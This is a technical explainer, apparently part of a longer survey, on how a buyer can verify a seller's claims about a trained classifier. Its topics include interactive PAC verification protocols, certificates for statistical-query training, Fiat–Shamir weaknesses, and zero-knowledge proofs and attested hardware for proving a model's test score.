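Goldwasser and colleagues therefore have the buyer run the algorithm and send its queries to the seller. Some of the queries are messages whose labels the buyer already knows. "Adding" two messages here means forming a message that has exactly the features found in only one of them.

1. The buyer takes m random labelled messages, secretly picks one feature, i*, and flips it in all of them. Adding the flipped messages together in every combination gives a set H of up to 2^m messages. The buyer sends the seller a random basis of H, which is a short list of messages that generates the same set.
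2. The seller takes every message in H, flips each of the n features in turn, and returns the correct label of every message this produces.
3. Flipping i* back restores the buyer's original messages, so they are among those the seller has labelled. The buyer rejects if any of their labels is wrong.
4. Otherwise, the buyer uses the seller's labels to compile a list of sets that may have large coefficients.

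The fourth step must find parities that f matches only some of the time. In the example, f agrees with χ_{1} on 75% of messages. Flipping feature 1 changes the label only when the message comes from a new sender, which happens half the time, so comparing the labels before and after the flip is no better than tossing a coin.

The algorithm avoids this by guessing the parity of each message in the basis. The guesses determine the parity of every other message in H, because the parity of a sum follows from the parities of its parts. To decide whether a feature is in T, the algorithm compares the guessed parity of each message in H with the seller's label for the same message with that feature flipped. Each comparison counts as one vote. If the guesses are right, a vote is wrong only if f differs from the parity on the flipped message. So about 75% of the votes are right, and the majority gives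 the correct answer.

The buyer doesn't know which guesses are right, so they try every combination. This is feasible because m is small. For 100 features and coefficients of at least 0.5, m is 16, which gives 65,536 combinations.

Finally, the buyer estimates the coefficient of every set on the list from their own random samples, and adds up the sets' parities, weighted by these estimates. The buyer uses the seller's labels only to help find the sets.

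### Why the buyer catches a lying seller

Let τ be the size of the smallest coefficient the buyer wants to find. The rule f, or its opposite, agrees with the corresponding parity on at least a fraction ½ + τ/2 of messages. If the seller lies about at most τ/4 of the labels for each flipped feature, most of the votes are still right. To hide a set reliably, the seller must therefore lie about more than τ/4 of the labels for at least one feature.

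The buyer picked that feature as i* with probability 1/n. If so, at least one of the known labels is false with probability at least τ/4. The buyer therefore catches the seller in each round with probability at least τ/(4n), or 1 in 800 for n = 100 and τ = 0.5. At 95% confidence, the protocol runs 3,462 rounds with fresh samples, which takes 55,392 labelled messages.

The seller can't avoid the known messages. If all combinations of features are equally common, flipping a feature in a random message gives another random message, so the seller learns nothing about i* from H. Because the basis is random, the seller also can't tell which members of H came from the buyer's samples.

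Goldwasser and colleagues note that all the rounds can run in parallel, so the conversation consists of one question and one reply. The seller can't prepare the reply in advance, because the question depends on the buyer's samples.

The protocol is efficient only in the sense that the work grows polynomially. In this example, the seller has to label up to 23 billion messages. A guarantee for all 4-sparse rules with slack ε = 0.02 requires τ = ε/(4t) = 0.00125, and the seller would need about 4 × 10^23 labels.

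The guarantee is also for squared error, because the buyer's weighted sum is a score that need not be exactly +1 or −1. If the correct rule is t-sparse, the buyer can round the score to the nearer label and get a filter with an error rate of at most ε. Otherwise, a small excess in squared error does not guarantee that the rounded filter's error rate is close to the lowest possible.

### Using fewer samples

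In the protocol above, the number of samples the buyer needs grows with the number of features, n. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) removes this dependence. In its protocol, the buyer can find the t largest coefficients to within ε using a number of samples polynomial in t/ε.

Their buyer randomly divides all the sets T into enough groups that no group is likely to contain two large coefficients, then estimates the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in each group. Small coefficients contribute very little to this sum when the group also contains a large one. Suppose a group contains one coefficient of 0.5 and 7,500 coefficients of 0.01. The small ones contribute three quarters of the sum of squares but only about 0.1% of the sum of fourth powers, so the fourth root of the latter sum is almost exactly 0.5.

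This tells the buyer the size of the largest coefficient in each group, but not which set it belongs to. The seller supplies the sets, and the buyer estimates their coefficients. If a group should contain a coefficient of 0.5 and the seller names no set in it with a coefficient near 0.5, the buyer rejects.

Estimating the fourth powers requires the labels of specially constructed messages, so the buyer again has to ask the seller. The buyer places one message whose label it already knows at a random position among the Q queries. Each query looks like a random message by itself, so the seller can't tell which label the buyer can check. A seller who lies about a single label is caught with probability 1/Q, and the buyer repeats the process until a lying seller is unlikely to go undetected. Gur and colleagues put the total at roughly Q² random samples. The method also works for other algorithms,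 provided that the buyer can choose all the queries in advance and construct them to include a given known message.

They apply it to rules that small, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates can compute. Even when such a circuit labels every message correctly, finding a good classifier from random samples alone is a long-standing open problem. When the circuit matches the labels only approximately, the best known learner uses queries. A learner that did as well from random samples alone would also solve the noisy parity problem much faster than any known method. If the seller answers the queries, the buyer needs only random samples.

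The guarantee is weak, however. The error rate of the buyer's classifier may exceed the lowest in the class by a factor that grows as a power of log n, where n is the number of features. If that factor were (log₂ n)², it would be about 44 for 100 features, so if the best classifier in the class had an error rate of 1%, the buyer would be guaranteed only an error rate of at most 44%. The number of samples and the computing time needed also grow faster than any polynomial in n, though more slowly than an exponential.

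The results are better for juntas, which are rules that depend on only k of the n features. The buyer needs 2^k samples times a polynomial in k/ε, again regardless of n. The seller can also learn from random samples, but the number needed grows with log n, so the buyer saves only a logarithmic factor. Finding the k features without the seller's help is harder, because for k = 5 and n = 1,000 there are about 8 trillion possible sets.

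### Having the seller prove a computation

In principle, the seller can take over the search for any finite class of classifiers. Gur and colleagues describe a general protocol in which the buyer draws enough labelled messages to learn the class and sends them to the seller. The seller returns a classifier and proves that no classifier in the class has an error rate on those messages that is lower by more than a small margin, so the buyer doesn't have to repeat the search.

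The proof uses a general protocol called GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. It works for any computation that can be written as a regular circuit of modest depth. Here the circuit runs every classifier in the class on every message in parallel, counts the mistakes, and compares the seller's classifier with the best. The buyer and seller work backwards from the circuit's output. At each layer, a technique called sum-check reduces a claim about that layer to one about the layer below. The last claim is about the circuit's input, which the buyer can check because it is the buyer's own messages and labels. The buyer's computing time is roughly proportional to the length of the input plus the depth of the circuit, and grows only with a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size.

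Suppose the class contains a million filters, each defined by six cut-offs with ten possible positions. By the earlier calculation for a million candidates, 87,522 messages are enough to measure every filter's error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The seller runs every filter on every message, which takes almost 88 billion evaluations. The buyer reads the messages and checks the proof. If no filter made fewer mistakes on the sample than the seller's, the seller's filter has an error rate within two percentage points of the lowest in the class.

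The buyer saves computing time but still needs as many labelled messages as someone learning without a seller. The proof shows only that the seller searched the sample correctly, and the buyer can trust the result only because they drew the sample themselves.

For richer classes, even an honest seller can't do the computation the protocol requires. With 100 features, the seller would have to run all 2^100 parity rules. Gur and colleagues present the protocol partly to show that PAC verification becomes trivial if the honest seller may have unlimited computing power.

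In a second version, the buyer also needs fewer labels because it hides labelled messages in a large unlabelled batch, as in the spot check. The seller labels the whole batch before proving the search. For ε = 0.02 and 95% confidence, 1,476 labelled messages are enough, however rich the class is. The buyer still needs the same total number of messages as before.

This doesn't contradict the previous section's lower bound of √d/ε² labelled samples. That bound allows identical messages to have different correct labels, whereas Gur and colleagues assume each message has only one.

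### If the messages are not uniform

The general protocol with GKR works for any distribution of messages. The protocols for Fourier coefficients, constant-depth circuits and juntas require every combination of features to be equally common. In real traffic, this would mean that half of all messages contain a link, half come from a new sender, and messages with links are no more likely than others to come from new senders.

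If the assumption is false, the seller can cheat. Suppose every real message has a subject line, and "has a subject line" is one of the features. Adding two such messages gives one without a subject line, so about half of the messages the buyer asks about have none. The seller knows the buyer can't already have labels for these, so the seller can lie about all of them without risk.

The buyer could avoid this by generating messages from random bits with a public program and using the bits as the features. The bits would be uniform by design, but there is little reason to expect the correct label to be a sparse function of them.

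Testing whether the features are uniform would take about a quadrillion messages for n = 100, but the buyer doesn't need to know that much. Bun and colleagues suggest comparing two distributions P and Q only through the classifiers in a class F. Their fooling distance is

dist_F(P, Q) = the largest difference, over all f in F, between the shares of P and Q that f blocks

For example, there are at most about 2.6 × 10^16 decision trees of depth three over messages with 100 yes/no features. By the union bound, about 52,000 unlabelled messages are enough to estimate the share of messages that each tree blocks to within two percentage points. The buyer will notice if any tree's share differs from its value under the uniform distribution by more than four points.

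Going through every tree would take too long, but Bun and colleagues show that a suitable learning algorithm can do the check. The buyer mixes equal numbers of real messages and computer-generated uniform ones, then trains a classifier from the class to tell them apart. If the fooling distance is Δ, the best classifier in the class has an error rate of ½ − Δ/2. With a distance of 0.04, it errs on 48% of the messages, and if the two distributions are the same, no classifier has an error rate below 50%.

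This check compares how often a filter blocks real and uniform messages. To show that its error rate is also similar on both, the buyer has to compare how often the filter is wrong. Bun and colleagues show how to do this with the same kind of test if the buyer can query correct labels. They use the test to learn decision trees, but their learner relies on the answers to its queries being correct, so a buyer couldn't simply send those queries to the seller.

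They also define testable PAC verification, in which an honest seller is required to succeed only when the messages follow the assumed distribution, but a dishonest seller must fail whatever the distribution is. A wrong assumption could then cause the buyer to reject a good filter, but not to accept a bad one. The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol does not satisfy this definition, because a dishonest seller can cheat when every message has a subject line.

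Bun and colleagues show that testable verification can't be much easier than a certain kind of identity test. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether labels are fair coin flips or some filter in the class errs on less than 46% of messages. The buyer can run a testable protocol with a slack of one percentage point while simulating an honest seller who believes the labels are coin flips. If they are, every filter errs on 50% of messages, and the protocol should accept. If some filter errs on less than 46%, the protocol has to either reject or produce a filter that errs on less than 47%. The buyer can detect an error rate that low with a short test.

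A lower bound for this test therefore also applies to testable verification. The bound depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in the class can fit coin-flip labels on m messages from the assumed distribution. If the fit is still noticeably better than chance at some large m, every testable protocol needs on the order of √m samples. Conversely, a good identity test leads to a verification protocol that works for any distribution, like the one for intervals in the previous section.

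### When the two sides see different labels

The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol also assumes that the buyer and an honest seller always agree on the correct label. If they disagreed on only one message in 10,000, an honest seller would have a 0.4% chance of passing all 55,392 checks in the example.

The vote that finds the sets is much less sensitive to false labels. With τ = 0.5, it still works when up to 12.5% of the messages for each flipped feature are labeled falsely. Suppose the buyer's and the seller's labels are each wrong on 5% of messages, independently. They then disagree on 9.5%. If the seller's labels were wrong on 12.5%, they would disagree on about 16%. A buyer might therefore count the disagreements for each feature and reject if there are too many. This would take more samples, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result only for labels without noise. The buyer's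 own errors would also shrink every estimated coefficient by 10%, for example from 0.5 to 0.45.

Couteau and colleagues' protocol for reviewers who disagree makes a similar allowance when checking a simpler claim, the error rate of a fixed model. For graded scores, the buyer uses a randomised comparison that fails with a probability equal to the difference between the buyer's and seller's scores. If the seller scores an output at 0.7 and the buyer at 0.6, the comparison fails 10% of the time. But the protocol does not show whether a better classifier was available.

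## Can one published certificate serve every user?

The conversations in the previous section start from the buyer's own samples, so the seller needs a new one for every buyer. Ngo and Kim point out that both sides have to be online at the same time, and that answering a new set of challenges may mean repeating the original training. A seller who has paid for an expensive training run may agree to this once or not at all. If the seller does it once, with a single auditor, everyone else has to trust the auditor, as with a published test. A hospital also learns little if the auditor's messages all came from banks.

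Ngo and Kim want the seller to publish the classifier once, with a certificate that each buyer checks against samples of their own traffic. They call it a publicly verifiable certificate of statistical validity. A seller could also publish the certificate of loss for cut-off filters as a single message, but Ngo and Kim's construction covers a large family of learning algorithms.

### What a buyer learns by accepting

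A learning goal specifies a set G(D) of valid classifiers for every distribution D. For example, G(D) might contain every classifier with an error rate within ε of the lowest in a class. A scheme for this goal has universal soundness if, for every buyer's distribution D_V and whatever the seller publishes, the buyer either rejects or gets a classifier in G(D_V), except with a small probability γ.

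This condition doesn't involve the seller's training data. Ngo and Kim point out that the condition only restates ordinary soundness. From the hospital's point of view, an honest seller who trained on bank messages is just another prover who might be cheating, and soundness already covers every such prover. The restatement matters because buyers with different distributions all receive the same published certificate.

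Completeness is a weaker guarantee, because an honest certificate is sure to pass only if the seller's and the buyer's distributions are identical. A hospital may therefore reject a filter that would work well there. If the hospital accepts, its traffic may still be very different from the banks', because the two only have to be similar in the averages that the training program used.

"Valid" means that the classifier meets the learning algorithm's guarantee on the buyer's distribution. As with PAC verification, a valid classifier can still have a high error rate. For many training programs, including most of those that produce large neural networks, nobody has proved a useful guarantee. G(D) can then be the set of classifiers that the program could have produced from roughly correct averages, and the certificate proves only that the classifier is in this set.

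The failure probability applies to each buyer separately. If 100 buyers check a false certificate, each with a 5% chance of a mistake, about five may accept it.

### Why learning takes more data than checking

A statistical query is a request for the share of messages with some property, such as "contains a link and deserves blocking", or for the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. An answer is accurate if it is within a tolerance τ of the true value. Many learning algorithms need only such answers, not the individual messages. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) gives least-squares regression and gradient descent as examples. Gradient descent repeatedly uses queries to estimate how the average loss would change if the weights changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights. The best-known exception is the parity rules of the previous section, which a learner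 can find from samples but not from statistical queries.

If someone writes down all k queries in advance, one sample can be used to answer them all. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, ln(2k/δ)/(2τ²) messages are enough, the same number as for testing k candidates on one test set. But in gradient descent each query depends on the earlier answers, and this adaptivity can make a reused sample badly misleading.

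Suppose the correct labels are coin flips, so every filter has a 50% error rate. A developer scores 10,000 random-guessing rules on the same 10,000 messages, reverses every rule that scored below 50%, and lets the rules vote. Each rule is now right on about 50.4% of these messages, and the vote is right on about 79% of them but only half of fresh messages. The last query, for the vote's accuracy, gives the misleading answer because the vote depends on all the earlier answers. To keep this overestimate below a fixed size, the number of messages has to grow in proportion to the number of queries, so reusing the sample is hardly better than drawing a fresh one for every query.

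Less precise answers reduce the problem. In Blanc's method, each answer is the average of v random yes/no votes, each based on one message picked at random from the sample. Blanc proves that k such answers reveal at most about 4kv/n nats of information about a sample of n messages. If the answers reveal I nats, a standard inequality implies that the sample's average for the next query differs from the true value by at most about √(I/(2n)) on average. With v = 1/τ², this bound is √(2k)/(τn), which is below τ once n exceeds √(2k)/τ². The full proof adds logarithmic factors.

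Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, show that no efficient method can do much better in general. They adapt a technique for tracing pirated television, in which a company gives each subscriber a slightly different version of every episode and uses the pirated copies to identify who is leaking them. Similarly, an analyst can use the answers to about n² queries to identify which n messages are in the sample. The analyst can then ask what share of all messages are on that list. The share is 100% in the sample but may be close to zero among all messages. A sample therefore needs on the order of √k messages to give accurate answers to k adaptive queries.

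This limit holds if standard cryptography is secure and whoever answers the queries has limited computing power, or if the number of possible messages is enormous. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had already shown that one dataset is enough to answer a number of adaptive queries nearly exponential in its size, but the known methods take exponential time.

### Turning the answers into a certificate

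The buyer doesn't need to choose queries adaptively, because the seller has already gone through them one by one. For a training program that uses no random numbers and tolerates errors of up to τ in every answer, the procedure is as follows.

1. The seller runs the program, measures each average it requests to within τ/3, and publishes the resulting classifier and the list of answers.
2. The buyer runs the same program, but takes the answers from the list. The program determines the first query, the first answer determines the second query, and so on, so the buyer recovers all k queries. The buyer rejects if the program doesn't output the published classifier.
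3. The buyer draws fresh messages, measures all k averages to within τ/3, and rejects if any of them differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3.

If the seller and buyer have the same distribution, both measurements are within τ/3 of the true average, so they differ by at most 2τ/3 and an honest certificate passes. If the buyer accepts, each published answer is within 2τ/3 of the buyer's measurement, which is within τ/3 of the true average for the buyer's traffic. Every answer is therefore accurate to within τ, and the program's guarantee applies to the buyer's distribution. A seller can still falsify answers by less than τ, but the program tolerates errors of that size.

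As in a plain test, the seller must finalise the list before the buyer draws the messages, and a revised certificate needs a new sample.

Ngo and Kim leave open how to guarantee acceptance when the two distributions are merely similar. The buyer and seller can tolerate some difference between the distributions by measuring more accurately. If both measure to within τ/6, the buyer can allow differences of up to 5τ/6 without weakening soundness. An honest certificate then passes as long as no average differs by more than τ/2 between the two distributions. The buyer needs four times as many messages to measure this accurately.

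### A certificate for 10,000 queries

Suppose a training program adjusts a filter's 100 weights one at a time, going through all of them 100 times. Before each adjustment, it queries how the average loss would change with that weight. This takes 10,000 queries, each depending on the earlier answers. Suppose the program tolerates errors of three percentage points, so the seller and the buyer each measure to within one point.

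| Task | Messages needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Learning with a fresh sample for every query | 645 million |
| Learning with Blanc's method | 6 million, before constant factors |
| Checking the certificate | 64,497 |

The omitted constant could matter, because in this example a constant of about 100 would cancel the seller's saving from reusing the data. The buyer's figure already includes its constant. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) greatly reduced the dataset size at which a related method starts to beat drawing fresh samples for every query.

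The buyer still has to label 64,497 messages, because the loss depends on the correct label. A buyer who only wants to tell a 3% error rate from a 5% one can label 1,200 and ignore the certificate. The extra labels are needed to compare the published filter with others. A buyer who has them can also check the published filter's error rate with almost no extra work, by adding the query "how often is the published filter wrong?" to the batch.

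The certificate is short. If the seller rounds each answer to a tenth of a percentage point and counts the rounding error towards the one-point tolerance, each answer takes 10 bits and the whole list of answers takes 12.5 kilobytes. The list doesn't have to include the queries, because the buyer can recover them.

The computing time hardly falls. The buyer reruns the program and evaluates 10,000 queries on 64,497 messages, a total of 645 million evaluations. At a million evaluations per second, that takes 11 minutes. The seller's work is of the same order, about 1.2 billion evaluations before constant factors.

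For a large neural network, the certificate's length and the time needed to check it become prohibitive long before the number of samples does. Training a billion weights for 1,000 steps takes a trillion queries. The buyer would need only about 157,000 messages, but the certificate would fill 1.25 terabytes, and checking it would mean repeating the training. The training would also have to work despite errors of up to three points in the answer to each query.

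Buyers may worry that their published verdicts could be used to learn about individual messages. Ngo and Kim show how to check a certificate with differential privacy, which means changing one message in the sample can change the probability of either verdict by at most a factor of e^ε. This takes on the order of log k/(τε) extra messages. For ε = 1 and τ = 0.03, that is 3% of the main term, log k/τ².

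### Training programs that use random numbers

Many training programs start from random weights or process the data in random order, and their guarantees allow for a small chance of failure. That guarantee offers little protection if the seller can choose the random seed. Suppose 1% of seeds produce a bad filter. A dishonest seller who tries 500 seeds has a better than 99% chance of finding a bad one, and can then publish an accurate record of that run.

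If the buyer and seller interact, the buyer could supply the random numbers. Ngo and Kim divide the program's run into epochs, each of which uses new random numbers only at its start. A program whose only random choice is its starting weights has one epoch, while a program that makes a new random choice at every step has one epoch per step. At the start of each epoch, the buyer sends random numbers, and the seller returns the answers for that epoch. The buyer checks all the answers in one batch at the end.

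The seller now sees the random numbers before answering, which can break a program's guarantee. For example, a program might add a random offset to each answer before rounding it, so that small errors rarely change the result. A seller who knows the offset can push an answer just past the rounding boundary without exceeding the tolerance. Ngo and Kim's certificates therefore cover only programs that still work when the errors depend on the random numbers drawn so far. For other programs, the buyer can keep the random numbers secret and send the seller one query at a time, but this again requires the two to interact. Mutreja and Shafer independently include a similar result in the July 2026 journal version of their paper.

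### Replacing the buyer with a hash function

To publish a certificate for a randomised program, the seller needs random numbers that nobody can choose. The Fiat–Shamir method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, takes them from a cryptographic hash function. This function turns any text into a short string that looks random, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different string. At the start of each epoch, the seller hashes everything in the certificate so far and uses the result as the random numbers, and each buyer later recomputes the hashes.

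The seller can still change a digit, get new random numbers and try again. With several epochs, this makes cheating much easier than it would be against a live buyer. Suppose cheating requires a one-in-1,000 draw in each of three epochs. Against a live buyer, the seller would succeed once in a billion attempts. With a hash function, the seller can vary the first part of the certificate until the first draw is lucky, keep that part, and move on to the second. This takes about 3,000 attempts in total.

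Ngo and Kim give a general bound. If a cheating seller succeeds against a live buyer with probability at most γ, then a seller who can compute t hashes succeeds with probability at most

C(t + ℓ, ℓ) · γ

where ℓ is the number of epochs and C(t + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items out of t + ℓ. To keep a seller who can compute 2^80 hashes below a success probability of 2^(−40), γ must be at most about 2^(−120) for one epoch and 2^(−818) for ten.

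A training program can reach such values by running many times in parallel and keeping the best result. If each run fails with probability one third, 76 runs are enough for one epoch and 517 for ten. Training for 1,000 epochs takes more than 45,000 runs, and each run adds its own answers to the certificate. The method is therefore practical for programs that make random choices only at the start, but not for those that make new ones throughout training.

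A seller with a quantum computer could do more damage. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (2020) gives an attack that makes q quantum queries to the hash function and whose chance of success grows in proportion to q^(2ℓ) instead of roughly t^ℓ.

These bounds hold in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as truly random, so that everyone can look up its values but nobody can predict them. In practice, a hash function is a short public program, and a dishonest seller can put a copy of it inside the training program. The training program could then compare its random numbers with the hash of the certificate so far, and output a useless filter if they match. The program would have an excellent guarantee because truly random numbers would almost never match the hash, but with Fiat–Shamir they would match every time. Buyers therefore shouldn't accept a training program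 from the seller without reading it, even if it comes with a correct proof of its guarantee.

In 2025, cryptographers used a similar trick against a more general proof system. They wrote a program that computes the system's own hash function, and got the system to accept a false statement about the program's output. In his blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier writes that such attacks work only in highly contrived situations and that he doesn't expect them to lead to practical breaks. Certificates for programs without random numbers avoid the issue because they don't need a hash function.

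### A lower bound on the buyer's queries

The buyer's computing time grows with the number of queries, and some learning goals require an enormous number of them. Ngo and Kim derive this from how few samples their method needs. The buyer can check k queries with on the order of log k/τ² messages, but Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound for PAC verification is on the order of √d/ε² messages, where d is the VC dimension of the class. If τ is about as large as ε, log k must therefore be at least on the order of √d, so k must grow at least exponentially with √d. If the constant in the exponent were 1, a class with d = 10,000 would require 2^100 queries.

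This holds even if the buyer and seller can talk, provided the seller sees the buyer's queries. The argument does not rule out schemes with a much smaller tolerance. With τ = ε/10, the buyer would draw 100 times as many messages, which for d = 10,000 is on the order of √d/ε², so the argument no longer shows that k must be large. The argument also fails if every message has exactly one correct label, as Gur and colleagues assume, because the √d/ε² bound doesn't apply in that case.

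## What does a cryptographic proof of a test score establish?

In the procedures described so far, the buyer gets a copy of the filter and can run it. A seller who treats the weights as a trade secret may offer only an online service that returns verdicts. The buyer can still send the service 1,200 test messages and count its mistakes, but cannot tell what produced the answers. The seller could use a larger model or people to answer the test messages, then switch to something cheaper. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways in which providers of language models can save money unnoticed, such as sending requests to a smaller model or skipping layers.

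A zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) lets the seller prove a score without revealing anything about the weights beyond the score itself. The proof is short and consists of a single message.

### Turning a network into equations

The seller first publishes a commitment to the weights, then rewrites the entire evaluation as constraints on whole numbers modulo a large prime p. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the seller fills a grid with the numbers that come up in the calculation. The constraints require some cells to be equal, some to satisfy a polynomial equation, and some to contain only values from a fixed table.

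For example, many networks replace negative numbers with zero, so an input x becomes y = max(x, 0). The equation y(y − x) = 0 forces y to be either 0 or x. Two table checks then confirm that neither y nor y − x is negative, which rules out the wrong choice. Further constraints compare the network's outputs with the correct labels and count the matches.

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, for which the sum-check protocol is a faster method. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) used it in *SafetyNets*, which they believed was the first system for proving that a deep network ran correctly. Suppose the seller claims that the values of a polynomial g in n variables add up to y over all 2^n ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1.

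1. The seller sends a polynomial h in the first variable alone, which should equal g summed over all settings of the other variables.
2. The buyer checks that h(0) + h(1) = y.
3. The buyer picks a random number q below p. The seller now has to prove that g, with its first variable set to q, adds up to h(q) over the remaining variables.

After n rounds no sum remains, and the buyer evaluates g at a single point. A sum with a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

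If y is false, the seller can pass step 2 only by sending a false h. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d numbers, so the false h gives the right value at q with probability at most d/p. Over all the rounds, the seller goes undetected with probability at most nd/p. With p = 2^61 − 1, Ghodsi and colleagues put the chance of missing an error anywhere in the network at less than one in a billion.

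A buyer who knows the weights can do the final evaluation directly. In a zk-SNARK, the seller instead encodes the weights as a polynomial, commits to it, and proves its value at the one point the buyer needs. The Fiat–Shamir method supplies the random numbers, so the seller can publish everything as one message.

### The exact claim

Suppose the seller has published a commitment, the network's architecture, and a list of N inputs with their labels. The proof then establishes the following:

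*Except with negligible probability, a seller with limited computing power who produces an accepted proof knows weights that match the commitment and with which the network gives the listed label on exactly s of the N listed inputs.*

This sentence mentions neither a distribution nor an error rate.

The proof also applies to a rounded copy of the network, because the constraints use whole numbers. Ghodsi and colleagues multiplied the inputs and weights by fixed factors and rounded the results. On a set of handwritten digits with noisy backgrounds, the validation error was 18.8% when both factors were 4, and 3.6% when both were 16. If the seller proves a score for the rounded copy but runs the original, the buyer has to add the share of messages on which the two disagree to the proved error rate. Song warns that the two can diverge on long texts.

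### What the proofs cost

South and colleagues built a general tool that converts models from a standard file format into constraints. Later systems specialise in language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports times for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B.

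| System and model | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghodsi and colleagues, speech network, up to 2,048 inputs at once | 12 million | 5% on top of running the network | under 8 KB | 8 to 82 times faster than running the network |
| South and colleagues, small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 15 KB | 0.03 s |
| South and colleagues, nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 min | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s |
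| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, MobileNet v2, one training step on one image | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 KB | 0.01 s |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| Liang and colleagues, four language models, 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 s | 17 to 20 MB | under 0.5 s |

*Except in the first row, each figure is for a single input. The systems ran on different hardware and do not all prove the same thing.*

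The low overhead in the first row requires the buyer to know the weights and the network to square numbers where most networks would use an operation like max(x, 0). Liang and colleagues estimated the times in the last row by measuring the main operations separately on synthetic data and adding up the results. These times exclude the commitment to the weights, which takes another two to three and a half minutes but only has to happen once per model.

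*zkGPT* (2025) proves an evaluation of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor, according to *Sable* (2026). *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) puts the size of that proof at about 101 KB. *Sable*'s own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 30.2 trillionths for zkLLM on a smaller model. Part of the difference comes from faster hardware. *Sable* also doesn't hide the weights, though FlashProve does and is about as fast. Song reports that even FlashProve needs 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as a fast commercial setup takes to process the same input text.

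A test score requires many evaluations. If the filter were the size of nanoGPT and classified each message in one step, proving its answers to 1,200 messages would take almost 39 days on one machine. Figures from Liang and colleagues imply 14 to 20 hours for a filter with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and messages of 512 tokens. At *Sable*'s rate, a model with 32 billion parameters would take about three to four hours. Proofs for small models are cheap; Waiwitlikhit and colleagues evaluated a film recommender on 14,979 samples, with proof, for $10.59.

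For a large test set, the seller can prove only a random sample of the answers. Suppose the seller publishes the filter's answers to 10,000 messages, and a public lottery then picks 299 of those answers for the seller to prove. If all 299 proofs are valid, the buyer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the published answers are false, and can add one percentage point to the error rate to allow for these. For the filter with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the sample takes three to five hours, compared with five to seven days for all 10,000 answers.

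Sampling within each evaluation is riskier. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only some of a network's layers, and reports one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. But a seller may need to falsify only one layer to change a verdict. Suppose the proof covers a random tenth of the layers in each evaluation, and a filter makes 60 errors on 1,200 messages when the buyer accepts at most 46. A seller who falsifies one layer in each of 14 evaluations meets that limit and escapes detection with probability 0.9^14, or about 23%.

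### Attested hardware

The seller can avoid these drawbacks by running the test on a chip with a built-in secret key. The chip signs a statement identifying the program and weights it ran and the output, and the buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The seller doesn't have to turn the network into constraints, so the chip can run the model the seller actually uses, without rounding its numbers.

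In exchange, the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that the buyer must also assume nobody can tamper with the chip, which is hard to check independently. Song adds that the buyer has to trust the chip's internal software and its resistance to attacks that read secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can sign any score.

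A zk-SNARK rests on mathematical assumptions instead, such as the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. Liang and colleagues estimate the security of their system at about 127 bits, so a forgery would take roughly 2^127 steps. Some systems also need public parameters that somebody has to generate honestly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues can use parameters that more than 75 parties contributed to, which are secure if at least one party was honest. The buyer also has to trust the software that translates the network into constraints, or have someone audit it.

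For the filter, the choice between the two depends on whether the buyer worries more about the manufacturer or the cost. Both establish only that a particular model got a particular score.

### What a correct score leaves open

South and colleagues give the example of researchers who keep a model's weights private but want to prove that a model with the claimed score exists. But if the test set is public, such a model usually exists anyway, because a large enough network can memorise the answers.

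The proof also looks the same if the seller chose the test set to suit the filter, or scored many candidates and proved only the best score.

Goldwasser and colleagues' objection to relying on proofs of correct computation applies here. Two filters could give the same answers on all N test messages, while one is right and the other wrong on all messages outside the test. Correct evaluations would give them equal scores, so no check on those evaluations could show which filter is better on new messages. Ghodsi and colleagues similarly note that their system catches errors in running a model, but not the model's own misclassifications.

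The labels may also be wrong. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks for AI models, are broken. Given that estimate, even a flawless proof that a model passes 70% of these tasks leaves open how many of the sound ones it solved. It could be all of them, if the model failed every broken task, or only 40 of every 70 (57%), if it passed every broken task. South and colleagues concede that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

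The seller can publish a separate proof for each test input or combine them into one proof that reveals only the overall score. Separate proofs show outsiders every answer, so they can calculate the error rate for each language, but they could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. A combined proof prevents this copying but hides any language on which the filter does badly.

### Commit first, then draw the test

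The seller can't tailor the weights to a test that doesn't exist yet. Liang and colleagues therefore use the following order:

1. The auditor fixes the measure and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The seller commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test inputs and sends them to the seller.
4. The seller runs the committed model and proves its score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the range.

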